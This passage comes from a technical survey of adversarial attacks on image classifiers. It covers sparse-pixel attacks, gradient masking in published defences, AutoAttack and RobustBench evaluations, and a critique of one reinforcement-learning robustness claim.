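Here $p$ holds a proposed change for every pixel, and the mask $m$ is 1 for the $k$ chosen pixels and 0 for the rest. The attack updates $p$ with sign steps, as in ordinary PGD. To update the mask, it gives every pixel a score, adjusts the scores by gradient ascent, and selects the $k$ pixels with the highest scores. Scores carry over between steps, so the score of a pixel outside the mask can rise over several steps until the pixel is selected. If the mask stays the same for three steps and the classifier still predicts the correct label, the attack draws new scores at random.

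The attack has two versions. One updates the proposed changes only for pixels in the mask, and the other updates them for all pixels. Neither version is always better, so Zhong and Liu run both.

They also used Sparse-PGD for adversarial training, and showed that a weak sparse attack can make a network look far more robust than it is. They trained one CIFAR-10 network against PGD₀ and another against Sparse-PGD, and tested both with a budget of 20 pixels. The first was 56.0% accurate under PGD₀ but only 2.4% accurate under a combination of stronger attacks. The second, trained with the TRADES method, was 61.7% accurate under the same combination.

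### A smooth substitute for the count

Cinà and colleagues' attack, σ-zero, replaces the count with a function that has a slope:

$$\sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}$$

With their setting of $\sigma = 0.001$, a change of 0.5 in a value contributes 0.996 to the sum, a change of 0.1 contributes 0.91, and one of 0.01 contributes 0.09. Large changes therefore count as almost 1 each, whatever their size. The slope is steepest for changes of about 0.02, so the gradient mostly removes small changes and has little effect on large ones.

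On its own, this function leaves tiny changes in every value, and each still counts as a change. After each step, the attack therefore sets every change below a threshold to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises while the image is misclassified to remove more changes, and falls while the label is correct to keep more of them. The attack's loss is the logit margin plus 1 while the label is correct, and zero once the label is wrong. The attack therefore alternates between finding a wrong label and reducing the number of changes, without having to search for a penalty weight $c$.

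Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero with other attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images. FMN adjusts its budget during the search, and the Brendel–Bethge attack starts from an image that already has a wrong label and follows the decision boundary back towards the original. Each attack took up to 1,000 steps, and every attack in the table eventually succeeded on every image:

| Attack | ResNet-18, median values changed | Seconds per image | Robust transformer, median values changed | Seconds per image |
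|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD | 460 | 4.1 | 572 | 11.4 |
| FMN | 12 | 0.7 | 58 | 4.3 |
| Brendel–Bethge | 7 | 231.7 | 31 | 178.1 |
| σ-zero | 5 | 1.2 | 23 | 5.7 |

The medians are lower than they should be because images that the network already mislabels apparently count as needing zero changes. This would explain why one robust ImageNet network had a median of only 3, lower than the undefended ResNet-18's. The comparison between attacks is still fair, since they all ran on the same images.

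With a fixed limit of 100 values, σ-zero reached a 99.7% success rate on the ResNet-18 in 0.06 seconds per image. The better version of Sparse-PGD reached 95.4% in 0.16 seconds. On the robust transformer, σ-zero reached 78.8% and Sparse-PGD 66.3%.

The L0 ensembles that Scionis and colleagues built in 2026 rely mainly on σ-zero, which gets 8,500 of the 12,000 forward and backward passes in the largest one. On networks they hadn't used to build it, this ensemble scored between 98.1% and 99.8% of the best that any of three gradient-based attacks could do. The score therefore doesn't account for adversarial examples that all three attacks miss.

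### Searching without gradients

Some sparse attacks don't use gradients. The one-pixel attack uses evolutionary search, in which a program generates many candidate changes, keeps the most effective and combines them into new ones. This takes a great many trials. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* reports that on MNIST, SparseFool was more than a thousand times faster than the one-pixel attack and found perturbations 5.5 times sparser, but that on CIFAR-10 the one-pixel attack's perturbations were sparser.

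Sparse-RS is a simpler random search. It starts with $k$ random pixels, each set to a random extreme colour. In each step it swaps some of them for other random pixels and keeps the swap only if the loss improves. It swaps fewer pixels as the search goes on.

Random search is slow when the gradient would have identified the right pixels, but misleading gradients don't affect it. On the CIFAR-10 network that Zhong and Liu trained with Sparse-PGD and TRADES, accuracy was at least 81.7% under Sparse-PGD but 61.8% under Sparse-RS. They therefore combined Sparse-RS with both versions of Sparse-PGD in sparse-AutoAttack, which counts an image as robust only if all three attacks fail.

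In *RLGPA* (2026), the attacker has even less information and sees only the predicted label, not any scores. The attack starts from an image that is already misclassified and reduces the number of changed pixels, guided by reinforcement learning.

### Gradients that propose and losses that decide

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) combines the two approaches in an attack called Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS). It works as follows:

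1. Change $k$ random pixels to random values.
2. Use the gradient to predict how much each unchanged pixel would help if it changed, and how much each changed pixel is helping now.
3. Draw some pixels to add and the same number to remove. The draw is random but favours promising additions and unhelpful pixels.
4. Set each new colour value to 0 or 1, according to the sign of its gradient.
5. Run the network, and keep the swap only if the logit margin between the correct label and its strongest competitor shrinks.

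The attack doesn't propose the same pixel again until it has accepted a swap or run out of pixels to propose. Unlike JSMA, it can remove a pixel that has stopped helping, and it chooses a direction for each colour value separately.

The design came from measuring how accurately the gradient predicts the effect of changing a pixel completely. On a robust ImageNet ResNet-18, changing the 0.1% of pixels ranked highest by the gradient was predicted to lower the margin by 0.074 on average, but it raised the margin by 0.020. An attack that always takes the top-ranked pixels, as JSMA does, would do badly on this model.

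The gradient was much better at predicting the effect of removing a pixel than of adding one. On four robust ImageNet networks, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.63 to 0.65 for removing a pixel and 0.06 to 0.12 for adding one. On an ordinary ResNet-50, the figures were 0.43 and −0.17. This may partly explain why the Carlini–Wagner attack, which removes pixels, needs to change fewer of them than JSMA, which adds them.

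The most important step in GRS is checking each swap against the real loss. When GRS skipped this check and accepted every swap, the attack failed on between 9.1% and 24.0% more of the ImageNet images.

The next table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images when an attack can change up to 50 pixels, or 0.1% of the image. Each attack had 10,000 steps, and lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

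| Network | Sparse-PGD (mask only) | Sparse-RS | σ-zero | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 3.7% | 5.3% | 5.7% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| ResNet-18, robust | 5.3% | 6.5% | 5.5% | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| ResNet-50, robust | 10.5% | 9.5% | 8.1% | 7.6% | 7.7% |
| ResNet-50, trained by Wong and colleagues' method | 10.6% | 9.3% | 6.9% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| XCiT-S12 transformer, robust | 30.5% | 40.3% | 37.2% | 28.4% | 26.4% |

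GRS is about as strong as sparse-AutoAttack, but significantly stronger on the transformer. It needs the equivalent of 30,000 forward passes per image, while sparse-AutoAttack needs up to 70,000. On CIFAR-10, GRS took 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 images, and the three attacks in sparse-AutoAttack took 527 to 699 seconds. The comparison gives no running times for ImageNet.

The transformer's accuracy under GRS fell from 44.6% with a budget of 20 pixels to 14.5% with 100. Even the strongest attacks miss some adversarial examples. With 50 pixels, only 23.4% of the images survived both GRS and sparse-AutoAttack on the same model.

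### Pixels, colour values and visibility

σ-zero looks weaker here than in Cinà and colleagues' own tests, where it beat Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS on ImageNet. Part of the reason is what each study counts. σ-zero minimises the number of colour values changed, but the later comparison limits the number of pixels. An attacker with a budget of 50 pixels may change 150 colour values, and σ-zero isn't designed to use all three values of a pixel once it has changed one. The other attacks also had more steps in the later comparison, which helps random search in particular.

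JSMA also counts colour values, while Zhong and Liu count pixels, as Carlini and Wagner normally do. Carlini and Wagner say they used both counts when comparing their attack with JSMA, but their published table has only one set of CIFAR-10 figures, with no indication of which count was used. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) offers a smooth count that works for colour values, pixels or groups of pixels.

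Counting pixels rather than colour values better matches what a person sees, because a pixel that has changed colour is visible whether one or three of its values changed. But a perturbation that changes few pixels can still be noticeable, as Carlini and Wagner found with their L0 attack on MNIST. *SparseFool* (2018) calls very sparse changes imperceptible or negligible, but says they can become quite perceptible as the number of changed pixels grows.

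Zhong and Liu adapted Sparse-PGD to change pixels in blocks, which is closer to putting a sticker on a road sign than changing scattered pixels is. On a version of ImageNet with 100 classes, two blocks of 10×10 pixels reduced an undefended network's accuracy from 83.0% to 4.0%. A scattered attack that also changed 200 pixels reduced accuracy to zero, and a person would find it much harder to spot than the blocks.

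## What attack results show about a classifier

A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists within the budget. A failed attack doesn't rule one out, because the search may have missed it. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a weak attack overestimates it.

Counting an image as robust only if every attack fails on it gives a tighter bound on robust accuracy than using theّ strongest attack alone. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on 50 of 100 images and another fools it on 45, including 20 that the first missed. The first attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but the two together give 30%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) recommends combining attacks in this way.

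A lower bound on accuracy under attack requires proof. One way to certify an image is to calculate how far each logit can move for any change within the budget. If the correct logit can't fall below 3 and no other can rise above 2, no attack within the budget can change the label. Such calculations usually overestimate how far the logits can move, so an image without a certificate may still be safe. The lower bound from proof can nearly meet the upper bound from attacks. For one MNIST network with an L∞ budget of 0.3, Croce and Hein report that 93.32% of the test images are certified and 93.96% are still correctly labelled after their attacks, which leaves 64 of the 10,000 images undecided. On CIFAR-10 with large budgets, certified defences in 2020 could not match the accuracy that adversarially trained networks kept under attack.

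### Defences that hid their gradients

By 2018, researchers routinely tested defences with iterative attacks, and new defences appeared to survive them. Athalye and colleagues examined nine that a leading machine learning conference, ICLR, had accepted that year. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that follows from the defence's design. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The table shows four of them:

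| Defence | What it does | Accuracy under the original attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compress the image or rebuild it from other images | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Replaces the image with a more probable one nearby | 46% | 9% |

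The defences spoiled the gradient in three ways, and each needed a different remedy.

Some defences had no usable derivative. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before the image reaches the network. A pixel of 0.52 becomes 0.5, and a tiny change to it has no effect, so the derivative is zero. Athalye and colleagues' Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation runs the defence normally on the forward pass but replaces the rounding with a smooth function on the backward pass. The simplest choice is a function that returns the image unchanged. If the network's derivative at 0.5 is positive, the attack brightens the pixel, and once the pixel passes 0.55 the network receives 0.6. The gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps. Using the smooth function on the forward pass as well worked much worse or not at all.

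Other defences made random choices, so a gradient computed for one choice was misleading for the next. Attackers can overcome this by averaging the gradient over several choices, a method called Expectation over Transformation. Random resizing and padding allows 12,528 combinations of size and position, but an attacker needs only a sample of them at each step. Its designers had thought that attacking so many combinations would be computationally impossible. For stochastic activation pruning, which switches off units of the network at random, averaging ten gradients per step reduced accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.031. Its designers had tested it only with single-step attacks.

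The third group of defences ran a long computation on the image before classifying it, which made gradients vanish or explode. Here the attacker can search over a new variable that produces only images the defence would leave unchanged. Defense-GAN, for example, replaces each MNIST digit with the closest one that an image generator can make, so the attacker looks for adversarial examples among the generator's own images. Such examples exist, but Defense-GAN finds the closest image only imperfectly, and its errors made the attack fail. Athalye and colleagues then used the approximate backward pass and succeeded on 45% of the images, which makes this the defence they broke only partly.

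The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training seemed to raise accuracy to 80%, but the new attack reduced it to 30%. The encoded network did worse than one without encoding because it was trained against a weaker attack.

### Warning signs

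Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest an attack is failing because of the gradients:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one. The iterative attack should be stronger, so it has probably become stuck.
- An attack without gradients beats a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker knows more.
- An attack with an unlimited budget succeeds less than 100% of the time, although it could replace the image with one from another class.
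- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
- A much larger budget hardly raises the success rate.

The second sign appeared in the original tests of thermometer encoding. Images made on another network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%.

These signs show that something is wrong with the attack, and masked gradients are only one possible cause. For example, Kurakin and colleagues' one-step attack became less effective when it was allowed larger perturbations, even on a network that had no defence.

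The absence of warning signs is only weak evidence that a classifier's gradients are not masked. The ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues trained on single-step images had masked gradients, but it did not show the first sign, because iterative attacks still beat single-step ones on it. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test. They argue that the signs do not cover every case, particularly among defences that add random noise to the network.

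### AutoAttack

Many evaluations also failed because researchers chose a poor step size or loss, or used only one kind of attack. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to remove these choices. It combines four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail:

| Attack | What it does | Amount of search |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | PGD with an automatic step size, aiming for any wrong label | 100 steps |
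| APGD with a scale-free loss | The same search, aiming for one wrong label at a time | 100 steps for each of 9 labels |
| FAB | Looks for the smallest perturbation, much like DeepFool | 100 steps for each of 9 labels |
| Square Attack | Changes random squares without using gradients | 5,000 queries |

Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with steps of twice the budget, large enough to carry a pixel across its whole allowed range. Each step also includes momentum. In a run of 100 steps, APGD checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss hasn't improved since the last check and the step size didn't change at that check. After each halving, it returns to the image with the highest loss so far. The search therefore covers a wide area at first and then concentrates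 on the most promising region.

The scale-free loss is the difference of logits ratio (DLR). With $Z_{(1)}$ and $Z_{(3)}$ for the highest and third-highest logits, it is

$$\text{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{Z(x)_y - \max_{i \neq y} Z(x)_i}{Z(x)_{(1)} - Z(x)_{(3)}}$$

The numerator is the logit margin. For the chicken picture, with logits of 2.2, 1.0 and 0.3, the DLR loss is −1.2/1.9 ≈ −0.63. If the network multiplied all its logits by 100, the margin would grow to 120, but the loss would still be −0.63. A defence therefore can't weaken the attack by rescaling its logits. The loss needs at least three classes, because with two there is no third-highest logit.

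AutoAttack uses a targeted version that aims for each of the nine most likely wrong labels in turn. On one CIFAR-10 defence, this version reduced accuracy to 35.9%, compared with 48.4% for the untargeted version with five random restarts.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from published papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of them, and came within 0.03 points of the reported figure for the other. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for 8. They also tested nine networks with random components. Robust accuracy was lower than published for all nine, and by more than 10 points for seven.

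The next table gives the accuracy of five CIFAR-10 networks under each component, with L∞ budgets of about 8/255:

| Defence | Published | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Neural level sets | 43.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
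| Jacobian regularisation | 15.5% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |
| A replacement for the softmax loss | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |

The three gradient attacks give nearly the same results on the PGD-trained network. On the others, at least one component fails badly, and it isn't always the same one. Targeted DLR is the most reliable. Across all 49 networks, it was never more than 12 points worse than the best component, while cross-entropy was up to 89 points worse.

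On MNIST, Square Attack was the strongest or joint strongest component on all nine networks. It reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network to 88.6%, compared with 90.6% for both versions of APGD. A gradient-free attack that beats white-box attacks is one of the five warning signs, so this network's gradients were partly misleading. But the same sign appears on the MNIST network with a certified accuracy of 93.32%, so misleading gradients and real robustness can occur together. A warning sign is therefore a reason to try other attacks, and only those attacks can show how much of the robustness was false.

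### The best published networks

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, uses AutoAttack to rank defences. It accepts only networks that generally have non-zero gradients, give deterministic outputs and classify without an optimisation loop. These rules exclude the designs that most often hide gradients. AutoAttack can still miss adversarial examples, so RobustBench also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence, and aims to list the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

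In May 2026, the best of its downloadable networks were:

| Dataset | Budget | Accuracy on clean images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Ordinary networks score 0.00% on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10 under both budgets. The best CIFAR-10 network under L∞, from 2024, scores almost 30 points higher than Mądry and colleagues' network. But it gets 6% of the test images wrong without an attack, and changes of at most 8 brightness levels fool it on another fifth of them. The ImageNet budget is half as large, so the ImageNet figure isn't directly comparable with those for CIFAR.

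A classifier's high score under attack applies only to the kind of change the test allows. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, an ordinary network was 74.4% accurate, while three L∞-robust networks scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which helps on average across many kinds of corruption.

### Which parts of an attack matter

A defence that survives one implementation of PGD may not survive another. *AttackBench* compares 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and the attacks' designers. Each may use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. The benchmark scores an attack by how close its perturbations are in size to the smallest that any of the attacks found.

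The score compares areas under the robustness–perturbation curve. Suppose the smallest perturbations known to fool the classifier on two images are 0.02 and 0.04, and the tested attack needs 0.03 and 0.05. The areas are measured up to 0.04, where the best attacks have fooled the classifier on both images. The area is 0.03 for the best attacks, 0.035 for the tested attack and 0.04 for an attack that never succeeds. The tested attack has therefore removed 0.005 of a possible 0.01, so it scores 50%.

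For L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, the targeted version of APGD scored 97.6%, the best basic iterative method 94.6% and FGSM 62.9%. Even with an unlimited budget, FGSM fooled the networks on only 97.6% of the images. For L0, σ-zero scored highest, at 98.4%, although Cinà led the work on both that attack and the benchmark. No attack scored 100% in any category, so combining attacks still gives a better estimate than using one alone.

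Implementations of the same attack can differ more than different attacks do. Under L1 on CIFAR-10, the original version of APGD scored 90.9%, while the version in the ART library scored about 26%. ART restarts the search five times by default, which uses up the allowed passes before the attack can try smaller budgets. On ImageNet under L∞, APGD scored 97% in one library and 39.1% in the original code. These two versions use different default losses, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because both versions score about the same on CIFAR-10. *AttackBench* also found five programming errors, some of which made attacks crash.

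Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, separate the parts of an attack more systematically. They start from the Jacobian, which every gradient attack uses at least in part. An attack can then apply a loss, a saliency map, which decides how to weigh the pixels, and a norm, which turns the result into a step. The well-known attacks differ in these choices:

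| Attack | Loss | Saliency map | Norm | Further parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | Cross-entropy | None | L∞ | None |
| PGD | Cross-entropy | None | L∞ | Random start |
| JSMA | None | JSMA's own | L0 | None |
| DeepFool | None | DeepFool's own | L2 | None |
| Carlini–Wagner | Logit margin with a distance term | None | L2 | Change of variables, Adam |

Most parts of an attack are interchangeable. Sheatsley and colleagues combined four losses, three saliency maps (counting "none"), three norms and four optimisers, with an optional random start and an optional change of variables. This gave 576 attacks, of which only eight were already known. They tested the attacks on seven datasets, and no single combination was best. How much a part helped depended on the dataset, the norm, whether the network was adversarially trained, and the other parts of the attack.

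*AttackBench* found that most of the strongest attacks normalise the gradient, so its length doesn't determine the step size, and that none of the top-ranked attacks keeps a fixed step size. Only a few of them use momentum or Adam. The choice of loss matters most when a network's outputs are saturated, as with neural level sets. These comparisons are between whole attacks, so they don't isolate the effect of each part.

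### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

These tests can be applied to a claim in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée and colleagues, 2026), which trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning. During training, the network draws a label from its own predicted probabilities half of the time and picks one completely at random the other half. Training reinforces the choice only if it is correct. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained this way kept 55.77% accuracy under PGD with an L2 budget of 7.0, compared with 5.00% for the same network with ordinary supervised training.

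Zou and colleagues attribute the difference to the gradients. In the ordinary network, the gradients at successive attack steps had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, so the attack kept moving in a similar direction. In the network trained by reinforcement learning, the cosine similarity was about −0.2 and the gradients were much shorter. A negative value suggests that the attack jumps back and forth, which a smaller step might prevent, so adversarial examples may exist even if this attack doesn't find them.

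Other attacks confirm this. In the table, the networks in the last two columns also had adversarial training with FGSM:

| Attack | Supervised | Reinforcement | Supervised, adversarial | Reinforcement, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L2, 7.0 | 5.00% | 55.77% | 4.96% | 48.63% |
| PGD, L∞, 8/255 | 13.35% | 15.76% | 25.08% | 38.49% |
| PGD, L∞, 16/255 | 0.29% | 4.18% | 1.44% | 8.49% |
| Images made on the supervised network, L2, 7.0 | 5.81% | 8.29% | 9.53% | 30.88% |
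| APGD with cross-entropy | 15.42% | 16.71% | 24.87% | 36.27% |

Adversarial images generated against the supervised network reduced the accuracy of the network trained by reinforcement learning to 8.29%, while a direct attack with the same budget left more than half of the images correctly labelled. This is the second warning sign. The fifth also appears, because accuracy fell only from 74.98% to 69.05% when the L2 budget rose eightfold, from 0.25 to 2.0.

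A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a perturbation with an L∞ size of 16/255 has an L2 size of at most $(16/255) \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 3.48$. Every adversarial example the L∞ attack found at that size was therefore also within an L2 budget of 3.5. The network trained by reinforcement learning kept 65.52% accuracy under L2 PGD at that budget, although the L∞ attack had already shown that its true accuracy was at most 4.18%. More than 61 percentage points of the apparent robustness therefore came from the L2 attack failing to find adversarial examples that existed within its budget.

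That attack looks weak even on ordinary networks. It left the supervised network with 53.86% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, where the ordinary network on RobustBench scores zero. At the full budget of 7.0, a supervised ResNet-18 kept 46.08% accuracy without pretraining and 67.61% with it, slightly more than its counterpart trained by reinforcement learning. Zou and colleagues attribute this to the smoother functions such networks learn, but a failing attack is the more likely explanation.

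They agree that reinforcement learning alone doesn't remove adversarial examples. They still see a practical benefit, because attackers would need more than standard PGD. The benefit is small, since standard PGD with an L∞ budget was already enough.

The evidence is stronger for combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training. The combination beats supervised adversarial training under every attack in the table, including transfer, so masked gradients are unlikely to explain the whole advantage. But the reinforcement learning networks were trained for 2,000 passes over the data and the supervised networks for 100, so the reinforcement learning networks may also have trained on far more adversarial images. The advantage was also smaller on CIFAR-100, where the supervised network did slightly better under APGD with cross-entropy (19.02% versus 17.95%). A comparison with equally long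 supervised training would show how much of the gain comes from reinforcement learning.
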